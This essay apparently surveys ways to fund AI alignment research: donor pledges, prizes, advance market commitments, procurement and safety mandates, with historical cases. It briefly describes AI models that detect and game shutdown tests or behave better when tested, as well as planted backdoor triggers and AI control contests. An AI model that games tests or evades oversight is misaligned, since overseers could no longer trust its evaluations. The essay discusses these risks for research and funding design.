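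Even 1% of the founders' pledge would give alignment research more than $1 billion. The money would come from people whose wealth depends on an AI company and go to grant-makers who are already too busy to spend what they have. If researchers concluded that nobody should build much more capable systems for ten years, and governments took that advice, a donor who holds Anthropic shares would lose a fortune. Transformer expects groups that campaign for a pause to receive little of the money. It expects much more to go to evaluators and to researchers whose work makes Anthropic look responsible.

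Non-profits can shift their work toward funders' priorities without being pressured. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that they "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". Anthropic's new fund will be a wholly owned company, so Anthropic will control its decisions and can choose how much to disclose, though it has promised to report on the fund's activities.

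Some recipients have rules against this kind of dependence. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from the large AI companies. When the publication Transformer wrote about them, MIRI and two other safety groups had published no policy on gifts from AI company staff. METR can be strict because others want to fund it, but a two-person group with no other offer would find it much harder to refuse.

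Funders can distort mathematical research mainly by influencing which questions get studied. Who paid for a proof doesn't affect whether it is correct, though it can affect a judgement that a company's safety measures are good enough. Donors who work at AI companies may prefer theories that could improve the systems they are already building over theories that suggest building something else. Resolution decided against joining an AI company partly to stay free to say loudly that alignment is too hard, if that is what it finds. Its only funder so far is Coefficient Giving, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

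New donors could help neglected agendas if they made up their own minds. Suppose an unusual agenda has a 10% chance of appealing to any one donor. If five donors judge it separately, the chance that at least one of them pays is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

If all five follow the same adviser, it stays at 10%. Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders who would correct its blind spots. But newly rich employees are busy and mostly have never given away large sums, so many will probably ask an adviser, and Coefficient Giving is the most prominent.

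### Paying for research out of consulting profits

AE Studio, an American software consultancy, tried to avoid donors. Since 2016 it has built apps and machine learning systems for customers such as the airline Azul. It used to spend its research money on brain-computer interfaces, hoping they would make people more capable. In 2022 it decided that AI was advancing too fast for that to help, and moved its research to alignment. On its 2025 website, the company described this research as "self-funded and independent" and said that consulting profits paid for it. It also says that nobody can tell it to stop, because it has no outside investors.

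The money went to what AE Studio calls neglected approaches, a range of ideas that each have a small chance of being important. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 full-time staff work on them. They look particularly for methods that make a system both safer and more capable, which a company would have a reason to adopt. One example is self-other overlap, which trains a model to use similar internal representations when it reasons about itself and about others. The idea comes from evidence that such overlap in people's brains is associated with kindness and cooperation. Most of this work is experiments on existing models, so it has done little directly for agent foundations.

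The research team has survived, but its funding has changed, and by November 2026 AE Studio was describing it as "independent and grant-funded". Much of the work is now based at the AI Alignment Foundation, a non-profit that AE Studio founded. The foundation lists the UK AI Security Institute, the Amaranth Foundation and Anthropic among its funders. Consulting profits had never covered all of the research, and a Foresight Institute grant programme had already supported the work on self-other overlap.

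AE Studio has not explained why its alignment team moved from company profits to grants. On a generous reading, the profits let the team start without anyone's permission and build a record that grant-makers could assess, which most neglected agendas have not managed. But the consultancy's clients pay for apps and have no use for alignment research, so the subsidy could grow only as fast as the consulting business. Grants now pay for the team, so it depends on outside funders' decisions much as its rivals do.

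AE Studio's engineers may be more useful to theorists than its profits were. *AICRAFT*, a DARPA-funded scheme, invites alignment researchers to submit ideas for AE Studio to test in short pilots. Each researcher gets a report on the results, and AE Studio recommends the most promising pilots to DARPA for another three months of work. A theorist who has proposed a training reward but has no programmers could get a first test of it this way. The foundation also runs an eight-week research programme that pays each participant $12,000 and covers computing, according to AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026*. Three American defence and intelligence offices have judged AE Studio's work eligible for government contracts, which brings it closer to having a customer for the research itself.

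## Prizes, purchase commitments and public procurement

A donor who doesn't want to guess which researchers will succeed can use pull funding, paying for results more like a customer would. Someone then has to say in advance which results the donor will pay for, or at least who will judge them.

### How to imitate a buyer

A prize is the simplest of the three methods. The sponsor announces a condition for winning, a deadline and a sum of money. Entrants pay for their own work. Judges test the entries, and the winner receives the money while the others usually get nothing. Nobody, including the sponsor, has to use the winning entry.

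An advance market commitment makes the subsidy depend on whether users buy the product. Donors specify a product that doesn't exist yet, or that nobody makes in large enough quantities, and commit money to subsidise it. Firms develop the product at their own risk. If it meets the specification, customers who want it pay a small part of the price, and the donors' fund adds a fixed sum for each unit sold until the money runs out. In return, the firm agrees to keep selling at a low price afterwards.

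In public procurement, a government agency buys a product it needs for its own work. It buys early versions that are too expensive for ordinary customers and tells the makers what is wrong with them. Large orders give the makers practice, which lowers their costs until private customers can afford the product too.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, ran the scheme. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes its terms. The designers expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year, and a firm that promised to supply a share of that amount for ten years got the same share of the fund. A promise of 30 million doses a year secured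 15%, or $225 million. The firm could charge at most $3.50 a dose, and the fund paid a subsidy on top for the early doses.

GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010 and later increased that amount. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and firms were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and his co-authors estimate that by early 2020 the vaccine had immunised over 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives.

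The commitment doesn't seem to have sped up research. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries had been on sale since 2000, and vaccines that covered the strains in poor countries were already in late-stage trials. For its final evaluation, Gavi interviewed 71 experts and compared the uptake of three other vaccines, and found no evidence that the scheme had accelerated the development of new products. The scheme did encourage firms to sell multi-dose vials, which made each dose cheaper. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only in 2019, and it had also received a lot of push funding.

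The advance commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine probably had a large effect on supply. Gavi supported purchases of a rotavirus vaccine at about the same time, but without an advance commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received it at the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate. But a comparison with one other vaccine can't prove that the commitment caused the difference, and Gavi's evaluators thought demand might have been high without it.

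The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières objects in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that 82% of the money went to Pfizer and GSK, and that they made unnecessarily high profits. It also points to shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. Kremer and his co-authors, who helped design the scheme, reply that a low offer would have been riskier than a high one. They estimate that $3.50 a dose was a better choice than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse to take part.

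Economists had originally proposed such commitments for vaccines that nobody had invented yet, such as one against malaria. Political incentives favoured vaccines that were nearly finished, because firms with such products lobby harder than firms with early ideas, and politicians want a success before they leave office.

### Paying for something nobody can describe yet

For a product close to completion, the main problem is getting firms to build enough factories. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, analyse what changes when the research still lies ahead. In their model, a firm does the research if

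$$R \le \pi + \beta F$$

Here $R$ is the cost of the research, $\pi$ is the profit the firm could expect without the fund, $F$ is the size of the fund, and $\beta$ is the share of the fund the firm keeps after bargaining with the donors. Suppose the research costs $500 million, the firm could expect $100 million anyway, and it keeps half the fund. The donors then need to promise $800 million.

This assumes that the firm can't get the money for a useless product, but a specification written many years ahead may have gaps. Suppose the firm could make something worthless at no cost that met the written terms of the contract. The donors can't spend the locked-away money on anything else, so both sides would gain if the donors accepted the product and the two sides divided the fund. The firm would receive $\beta F$ whether or not it did the research, so even a very large fund would give it no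 extra reason to do any.

The remedy is to make the users pay something. A health ministry won't contribute even a few cents for a vaccine that doesn't work, so there is no sale and the fund pays nothing. Kremer and colleagues call the users' contribution a "kill switch". In their model, any contribution, however small, restores the firm's incentive to do the research.

A purchase commitment for alignment research could also require buyers to pay part of the price. Donors might pay 90% of the price of a new training method and leave AI companies to pay the rest. Companies would then reject methods that were useless or that ruined their products. But while a health ministry and its donors both want fewer sick children, an AI company mainly wants improvements its customers can see. It might pay its 10% for a method that hid a model's mistakes from raters. Some alignment research, such as a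 theorem about self-modifying programs, has no buyer who could be asked to contribute.

### Carbon removal

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers led by the payments company Stripe, made a similar commitment in 2022 to buy $1 billion of permanent carbon removal by 2030. In 2026 Frontier raised the total to $1.8 billion, with contracts that can run to 2040 (*$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth*, 2026). The buyers include Google, Shopify and Anthropic.

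Frontier's buyers pool their budgets, and its staff vet the suppliers. A supplier that is ready to grow gets a binding contract with a fixed price per ton, and the buyers pay once it has removed the carbon. Younger companies get advance payment for small purchases, and some researchers get grants. Frontier therefore doesn't expect the promise of later sales to pay for all the early research.

Deliveries have been slow. According to Frontier's *Progress*, by October 2026 the buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal, an average of $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5% of that amount. In a letter to its buyers, Frontier (2026) acknowledged that many suppliers had delivered late or fallen short in 2025. The field has grown quickly, from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds. Frontier is not the only cause, since more than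 350 other companies have also started buying.

Frontier had an advantage over any alignment fund because a ton of carbon dioxide counts the same whichever method removes it. Even so, in 2022 there was no independent registry or agreed procedure for verifying permanent removal. Registries now verify deliveries for all the main methods. A purchase commitment can therefore start before verification procedures are ready, provided people already agree on what to measure.

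Frontier's fund was large and open to any method, but its offer did not attract people to every promising one. Frontier believes that one of the cheapest methods may be to grind up alkaline rock and leave it in piles to absorb carbon dioxide from the air. Yet only a handful of the more than 500 companies it had examined since 2022 were trying this, so in 2025 its own staff began studying how to speed the method up.

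Frontier now wants each new deal to have a clear path to demand that will last after Frontier's own money runs out, for example from a government that is likely to pay for carbon removal or require it. Otherwise, a company could fulfil its contract and then have nobody to sell to.

### The desert race

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself across 142 miles of desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best got about seven miles. DARPA awarded no prize and offered $2 million for a second race in 2005.

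For DARPA's second race, 195 teams applied, 160 of them new (DARPA 2006). Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won. Two years later, according to DARPA, six vehicles finished a harder contest that involved merging, parking and driving in traffic. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, later started Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo.

The prize money alone can't explain the effort that teams put into the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge. The 43 semi-finalist teams included more than 1,000 people, so the prize came to less than $2,000 per person, and the rules forbade teams to charge their expenses to a government contract. People evidently also wanted to win a famous race, and some may have hoped for a job or a business afterwards. Some of the research also began before the prize, since Carnegie Mellon University, whose vehicles came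 second and third, had worked on self-driving vehicles since the 1980s.

DARPA chose a task that was hard to do but easy to judge. The winner was the vehicle that finished fastest, regardless of how its software worked. The organisers revealed the exact route only two hours before the start, so nobody could build a vehicle that was good only at that route. Running the contest was still a lot of work. Staff watched 136 videos and made 118 site visits to decide which teams could compete.

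DARPA kept the course of its desert race for driverless vehicles secret, and an alignment contest could do something similar by testing models on situations that no entrant has seen. But the contest couldn't easily test the outcome its sponsors care about. A vehicle that crossed 132 miles of real desert had done what DARPA wanted, whereas a model's passing a test today is only some evidence about how more capable models will behave.

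### Missiles, spacecraft and the first integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon. The first ones were slow, replaced only a few components each, and cost many times as much as the parts they replaced. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, aerospace customers wanted them anyway because small size and low power consumption were worth a very high price in a missile or spacecraft. Computers for the Apollo programme used 200,000 of the circuits, at $20 to $30 each. By 1965 the Minuteman II missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest user.

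Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, finds that the military paid for little of Jack Kilby's research at Texas Instruments, where he invented the integrated circuit in 1958. The company spent its own money because it expected large military orders, so the prospect of procurement worked much like a prize. Each branch of the armed forces had been paying for its own research into smaller electronics, but none had chosen the approach that succeeded.

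Purchase orders also reached firms that research contracts had largely missed. In 1959 new firms received 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63% of the industry's sales. An agency can test a circuit it is buying, but to give a research contract it has to judge a proposal, and it is easier to trust a company with a long record.

Large orders then made integrated circuits cheap. Each doubling of total production cut costs by 20% to 30%. At 25% per doubling, ten doublings reduce the cost by about 94%. In 1962 the American government bought every integrated circuit sold, about $4 million worth. By 1968 it was buying $115 million worth, but that was only 37% of sales.

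The Pentagon had much less influence once it was a small customer. In the 1980s it spent about $1 billion developing faster military chips. By 1988 only one type of aircraft was receiving them, partly because weapons programme managers did not want to risk an untried technology.

Procurement might help formal verification. An army or a nuclear laboratory has more reason than an advertising agency to pay extra for software that an AI agent cannot break out of, and DARPA's tests on the Boeing helicopter showed that such customers exist. But governments are only a small part of the market for AI, so few developers would redesign their main product to win a government order. Agent foundations has little to gain from procurement because its results are theorems, which only need to be proved once, so there is no cost per copy for large orders to bring down.

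### When is it worth entering?

A researcher who competes for a prize spends money now and may never get it back. Entering makes financial sense if

$$\text{promised payment} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{chance of being paid} \ge \text{cost}$$

The chance of being paid is the chance that someone who succeeds receives the money. It is below 100% if judges might fail to recognise the result, the sponsor might change its mind, or a rival might finish first.

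Two hypothetical projects each cost $5 million. One would build a verified software component, such as a program that keeps an AI agent inside its compartment. The other would develop a new theory of corrigibility in agent foundations.

| | Verified component | Agent foundations result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5 million | $5 million |
| Chance of success | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of being paid after success | 80% | 30% |
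| Payment needed | $62.5 million | about $830 million |

The component's team knows what it has to prove, and a computer can check the proof. The theorists may choose the wrong definitions, and even if they choose the right ones, the judges may not agree. A prize for the theorists would have to be more than half the size of the pneumococcal fund to justify one $5 million project.

The sponsor would usually pay nothing. With one entrant, the average payout in both cases is $5 million, which is what the project costs. But a $5 million grant would buy the same 2% chance without anyone setting aside $830 million. A prize is better value only if it attracts people with a higher chance of success whom a grant-maker would have missed. That seems likely for software verification, which thousands of people could attempt, but much less so for agent foundations, where a diligent grant-maker could meet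 most of the researchers in a few weeks.

Delay makes the required payment larger. If the money comes ten years after the spending and the researchers discount the future at 10% a year, the $830 million becomes about $2.2 billion. A clearer rule for winning would make the payment smaller. If the theorists had an 80% chance of being paid, $312.5 million would be enough. A grant that covered $4 million of the costs would reduce the original $830 million to about $167 million, so push and pull funding can work well together.

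These calculations leave out fame and enjoyment, which mattered a great deal in the desert. They also leave out fear of risk. A two-person group that doesn't have $5 million can't spend it on a 0.6% chance of a large payoff.

### The proposals of 2026

In 2026, as AI companies' staff prepared to give away large fortunes, several people proposed prizes and commitments for AI safety. The most careful proposal was Oscar Delaney's *AI safety prizes*. Delaney, who co-wrote the 2024 survey of AI companies' safety papers, argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner, solutions are easy to check, and publicity will attract more people.

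Delaney's favourite candidate is hardware for checking how AI chips are used. A sponsor could promise to buy a set number of devices that would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. Engineers can specify such a device in detail. It would not make any model better behaved, but governments would need something like it to enforce an agreement to stop training more powerful models.

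Another candidate is a contest in AI control, research that aims to limit the damage a model can do even if it has bad goals. Entrants would use a weak model to catch harmful actions by a stronger one. The rules would set a minimum success rate and a limit on compute.

Others suggested an AI safety contest worth at least $100 million, a fund to subsidise AI companies' purchases of safety tools, and standing rewards of $50,000 to $500,000 for specific results. One writer wanted to first spend a few million dollars asking experts which results would be most valuable. CGD offered donors a list of commitments worth $10 billion to $12 billion, from water sensors to antiviral drugs, none of them for alignment. CGD says few commitments have been made in the past because they are expensive, take time to design and lack institutions to run them. It proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to hold the money,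 arrange independent checks and pay the winners.

Delaney adds that donors who expect high returns on their investments could pay out more than twice as much by waiting. A reader replied that this helps only if donors expect higher returns than entrants do. An entrant who could also double the money in a year would value £2 million next year no more than £1 million today.

The main obstacle to a technical prize is describing a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail, and Delaney concedes that he is pessimistic anyone can do this. A large reward also gives people a strong reason to find gaps in the description. If a sponsor promised $1 billion for a model that always stopped in the shutdown trials, the cheapest way to win might be to train a model to recognise those trials.

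### Letting experts decide

A sponsor could appoint judges instead of specifying the winning criteria in advance. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment". A varied panel of safety researchers would award it only if they agreed with great certainty that someone had done it. Experts can notice when an entry exploits a loophole, and a finished theory is easier to judge than a plan for one.

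Disagreement among experts makes a prize less attractive to entrants, because even a successful entrant might not be paid. Suppose nine judges would each recognise a genuine solution 80% of the time, independently of one another. If the vote had to be unanimous, a successful entrant would have only a 13% chance of being paid. A simple majority would raise this to 98%, but the sponsor might then pay billions for a theory that four of the nine experts considered wrong. The 98% figure is also too optimistic, because real judges would share some blind spots.

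Entrants may also choose their work to please the judges. If most of the panel preferred experiments to theory, a theorist would have reason to run experiments instead or not enter. Judges can withhold a prize from entrants who thought they had met the conditions. XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large contests, awarded no grand prize in its competition for chicken and fish substitutes, although by one account several teams had passed the published tests.

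The judges would have to come from the same small group of experts whose time already limits grant-making. Delaney hopes that advanced AI could do some of the judging later. That could work for checking experiments or proofs, but an AI system should not decide whether AI systems like itself are safe.

A panel makes more sense for a smaller award that doesn't require a complete solution. A commenter on *AI safety prizes* (2026) suggested a "Nobel prize" for the year's best safety work, with prestige as the main reward. The commenter, who had seen several contests from the inside, thought recruiting entrants mattered more than offering a large sum. An annual award could make agent foundations more respectable if a theorist won it, but it wouldn't pay anyone's salary beforehand.

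### Paying for work already done

Prize judges know more about a paper's importance if they wait. Nobody could say in 2016 whether "Logical Induction" would matter, but ten years later judges could at least see who had built on it.

A reader of Delaney's proposal worked out a scheme that uses this advantage. For each of ten years, juries would reward whoever had done most to make things go well in that year. They would judge that year's contributions once a year for the next ten years and award $10 million each time. The scheme would cost $1 billion and end in its twentieth year.

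This could suit cheap research well. Work done in any one year would compete for $100 million in total, worth about $61 million when the work is done if researchers discount at 10% a year. Kosoy's two-person group costs about $400,000 a year, so it would need an expected share of only 0.7% to cover its costs. A one in fifty chance of winning a third of the money would be enough.

The group would still need to pay its bills in the meantime. Investors could cover them in return for part of any later award, which would give them a financial reason to look for good researchers whom others had overlooked. But they would need to understand the mathematics as well as a grant-maker does, and to trust that juries they had never met would still be awarding money ten years later. The first few awards would mostly go to people who had done the work without expecting to be paid, because people would believe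 the sponsor's promise only after the sponsor had kept it several times.

Juries would also struggle to decide who deserved the credit. CIFAR's evaluators had the same problem with ordinary research grants, whose goals are far less vague than "making things go well". A theory that prevented a disaster might look unnecessary afterwards, because the disaster never happened. Juries would probably favour visible contributions, such as a law or a widely used tool.

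### Problems a computer can check

Finally, sponsors can avoid this difficulty by paying for smaller problems whose solutions are easy to check. A mathematician can publish a conjecture in Lean and promise money for a proof. Nobody has to trust the winner or persuade a panel, so a successful solver is almost certain to be paid. The sponsor should also reward disproofs, such as Pochuev's counterexample to one of Wentworth and Lorell's conjectures.

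Agent foundations researchers already offer prizes for solving open problems on a small scale, and more money would probably attract mathematicians who have never heard of the field. AI has made it hard to decide how large a prize should be, because a problem that looks like a year's work may take an AI a weekend. A sponsor could start with a small prize and raise it every month until someone claims it.

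Theorem prizes reward proofs, which commercial AI is already making easier to produce, but not the definitions behind them. A prize for good conjectures would need human judges. Judging conjectures would be easier than deciding whether alignment had been solved, because the judges could wait a year or two to see which conjectures other researchers had used.

Sponsors can also make answers easy to check by hiding them in advance. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could find a secret trigger that changed a language model's behaviour. The organisers had planted the trigger, so they could easily check entries. Similar contests could test methods for finding hidden goals or dishonesty, with a new model each time, as DARPA used a new route. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops by accident in training.

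Verified components are the best fit for a full advance market commitment. Donors could specify software that confines an AI agent, pay most of the price for each company that installs it, and let those companies reject products that are too slow. Several firms could probably compete to supply it within a year or two. But verification start-ups already have investors and would lobby for specifications that matched what they were about to sell, just as GSK and Pfizer were well placed to sell vaccines they had nearly finished. The commitment would still put more confinement software into use, which might be well worth paying for.

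## Legal mandates that create demand for assurance

A donor can offer to pay most of the price of software that confines AI agents, but an AI company can refuse the offer. A government can require the company to show that its product is safe before selling it. Such a mandate obliges firms to produce assurance, which is evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Firms that need this evidence will pay for ways to produce it, and some of their money may reach research.

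### From a rule to a research budget

Suppose a country requires operators of delivery drones to show that their drones hardly ever injure anyone before they can fly over its cities. Someone has to decide what evidence is enough, perhaps a number of test flights without an accident or a proof about the flight software. An authority needs capable engineers to check that evidence, and the power to ground the fleet. Operators with no experience of producing such evidence buy it from test laboratories and verification companies. If approval costs $20 million for each new model, operators will gladly pay for a method that costs $5 million, so these laboratories and companies have a reason to fund research into one.

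Such a mandate can create most of the conditions for strong commercial demand. The operator becomes a buyer with a budget. The standard of evidence provides a way to rank rival methods, because operators have no use for a method that doesn't satisfy the authority. The result has a place in the product, since the drone can't fly without it, and the legal deadline brings the return sooner. Copying also matters less, because every competitor has to pay for approval.

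The process can break down at any step. If the duty is only to "consider" safety, a memo will satisfy it. If the standard of evidence is loose, operators will meet it with the cheapest tests. An authority with three inspectors, or one that can impose only small fines, may not deter anyone. Compliance companies may find well-written documents easier to sell than safer drones. And research that makes approval cheaper may only provide a quicker way to pass the test.

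### What testing can show

The standard of evidence largely determines whether a rule rewards proof. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than some limit, a tester needs enough trials that a system exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

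$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The costs below are based on an assumed cost of one cent to test a short exchange with a chatbot and $5 to test a long task for an AI agent.

| Failures must be rarer than | Trials needed without a failure | Cost at 1 cent a trial | Cost at $5 a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | $30 | $15,000 |
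| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | $3,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | $30 million | $15 billion |

A system also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. At half the allowed rate, it would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once in such a test.

Two papers from 1993 show what this means for software in aircraft, where regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.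 Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program to project how its failure rate would fall as programmers removed more bugs. The program would reach the required rate once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

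Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If nobody knows anything about a program beforehand, and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Establishing even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure.

AI systems are easier to test than aircraft in one respect. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing could demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that acts rarely and can be run much faster than real time. A chatbot can answer millions of test questions in parallel, and a large AI company could afford the $30 million that 3 billion questions would cost.

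But even when trials are easy to run, other doubts remain. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so confidence now depended more on the test equipment and on whatever judged the answers. If an automatic judge never detects one kind of harmful reply, more trials won't help. The trials also have to resemble real use, in which some people search for inputs that make the model fail. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. The count of trials also starts again with every new model.

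A limit of 1 in 1,000 therefore creates demand only for tests, because no company will hire mathematicians to write a proof when testing costs $15,000. Demand for proof comes from a limit of 1 in a billion on long tasks, where testing would cost more than most companies could pay. But proof may not be able to meet that demand. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof covers a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the real product may differ. They thought proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problems at the time.

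### The Orange Book

The American military tried to create a market for formal proof of computer security in the 1980s. Since about 1970 the Air Force had wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share without leaking secret data to one another. The Defense Department first paid contractors to develop such systems, but in the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria and evaluate commercial products against them. It issued the criteria in 1983 in the Orange Book, named after the color of its cover. The classes ranged from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required the maker to verify the design formally. Drafts had included a further class that required proof down to the source code, but the final version left it as a future possibility.

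Lipner (2015), who reviewed the Orange Book before publication, recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that officials expected computer makers to begin at a modest class called C2 and move up as the market grew. The government completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including some of new versions of the same product. Thirty-two were at C2 and only four at A1.

Digital Equipment, then a large computer maker, tried to build an A1 product that ordinary customers could use. Its VAX security kernel divided a computer into several virtual machines and controlled what they could share. Karger, Zurko and colleagues, who built the kernel, wanted customers to be able to keep their usual operating systems and applications. Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because, according to Lipner, the market was too small. Smith (1998), posting to a security mailing list about what seems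 to be the same project, blamed rising costs, the evaluators' requirements and expected trouble with export permits. Smith's post is one practitioner's recollection, but it fits with Lipner's explanation, since a more expensive product needs more customers.

The government had invited firms to build A1 systems but had not required many agencies to buy them. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", did require agencies that handled national security information to use systems of the lower C2 class. The number of evaluations at all levels rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994. Firms supplied the C2 systems that agencies had to use, but they had little reason to build higher classes, because commercial customers did not want the special controls on classified data that those classes required. A Navy experiment found that a message system built on these controls was almost unusable.

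Firms spent much of their effort on paperwork. Evaluators insisted on detailed design documents even for the lower evaluation classes, so firms hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers. In the late 1990s independent specialists began to look for weaknesses in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better than the rest. In 2014 the American evaluators concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

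Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it drew researchers into formal models of a kind of security that few customers wanted. The Boeing helicopter that withstood DARPA's attackers suggests that the idea of a verified kernel that keeps programs apart deserves a more favorable judgment. In 1990, a product built on that idea could be certified, but it had too few buyers.

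### Defence Standard 00-55

Britain went further and made formal methods compulsory for some purchases. Its Ministry of Defence circulated a draft of Defence Standard 00-55 in 1989 and issued an interim version in 1991. Suppliers of safety-critical software had to write a formal specification and a formal design, then give formal arguments connecting them with the code. Some suppliers protested that this was unrealistic. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes the standard as a forum where people throughout the field expressed their fears and hopes.

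The first project believed to have met the 1991 requirements was SHOLIS, a system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for helicopters to land or take off. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes the work. The engineers wrote about 150 proofs about the specification and design. Their tools then generated about 9,000 statements about the code that had to be proved, and a program proved three quarters of them automatically. The proofs took only about 7% of the project's 19 person-years.

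Proofs found another 50 faults in the specification after two teams had already formally reviewed it. Proofs about the specification found more faults per day of work than any kind of testing. Proofs about the code also found more faults per day than tests of its separate parts, even though much of that testing came first. One of these proofs revealed a sequence of events that broke a safety rule, and a developer then put the system into the forbidden state by pressing a few buttons on the test equipment.

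SHOLIS was a single project, not an experiment. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which wrote the software and owned the proof tools, and they could not compare how serious the faults were. Tests also caught errors in decimal arithmetic that the proof tools could not represent. Still, the project shows that a competent firm could meet the standard at a moderate cost, although suppliers had called it unrealistic.

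A separate team at Praxis reviewed the code proofs and a sample of the others, but the customer inspected none of them. A less careful supplier might have delivered much worse proofs without being caught.

The full version of the standard, published in 1997, kept the requirement for formal methods, but the requirement did not last. A September 2007 catalogue note on the UK Ministry of Defence's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/2(1997)* (1997) lists the standard as obsolescent because the ministry no longer required it for new equipment. The next version pointed suppliers to civil standards. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) reports that major European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to mandate formal methods for software at the highest safety level, where they are still only recommended. The small firms that sold proof were up against large, organised companies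 that would have had to pay for it.

### Railways and aircraft

The European railway standard EN 50128, first published in 2001, takes a softer approach. It "highly recommends" formal methods for software at the two most critical levels, and a supplier that uses something else has to justify the choice. The standard probably didn't create the demand, though, because the operator of Line 14 of the Paris Métro wanted proof before the standard existed. The line opened in 1998 with driverless trains and safety software that engineers had proved correct against its specification. Railway signalling also suits proof unusually well, because everyone accepts the specification that two trains must never occupy the same section of track.

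Aviation standards are even more permissive. DO-178C, published in 2011, sets out the steps that aircraft software developers must follow and the records they must keep. Its supplement DO-333 explains how a developer can submit formal proofs in place of some tests. The supplement is optional, but it helps firms that already think proof would be cheaper by making clear that regulators can accept the result. This kind of permission may help a neglected method, because a company won't pay for evidence that the regulator might reject.

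The aviation standards don't resolve the problem that the 1993 papers raised. DO-178C gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability because available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Certification relies mainly on the developer having followed a good process. Littlewood and Strigini had criticised the previous version of the standard for this. Their summary, which some people called a caricature, was that regulators required a very low failure rate, knew that nobody could demonstrate it, and used "some other, insufficient method of certification".

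A good process is some evidence of a good product, but less than one might hope. Suppose a method has produced acceptable software in all $n$ of its previous uses, and nobody had any earlier reason to trust or doubt it. Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance of success next time as

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten successes out of ten, confidence is about 92%, far less than a passenger would want. This figure also assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones.

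### A rule that forced a new technology

The best-known mandate that no existing product could meet dates from 1970, when the US Congress required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Manufacturers said they could not meet the dates, but by 1975 most new American cars had a catalytic converter. It passes exhaust gas over a catalyst that turns carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water.

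The rule worked because it limited exhaust emissions and let manufacturers choose the technology. Inspectors could measure the emissions in grams per mile, and manufacturers could not sell a car that failed. The government also had to require petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel, because lead ruins the catalyst.

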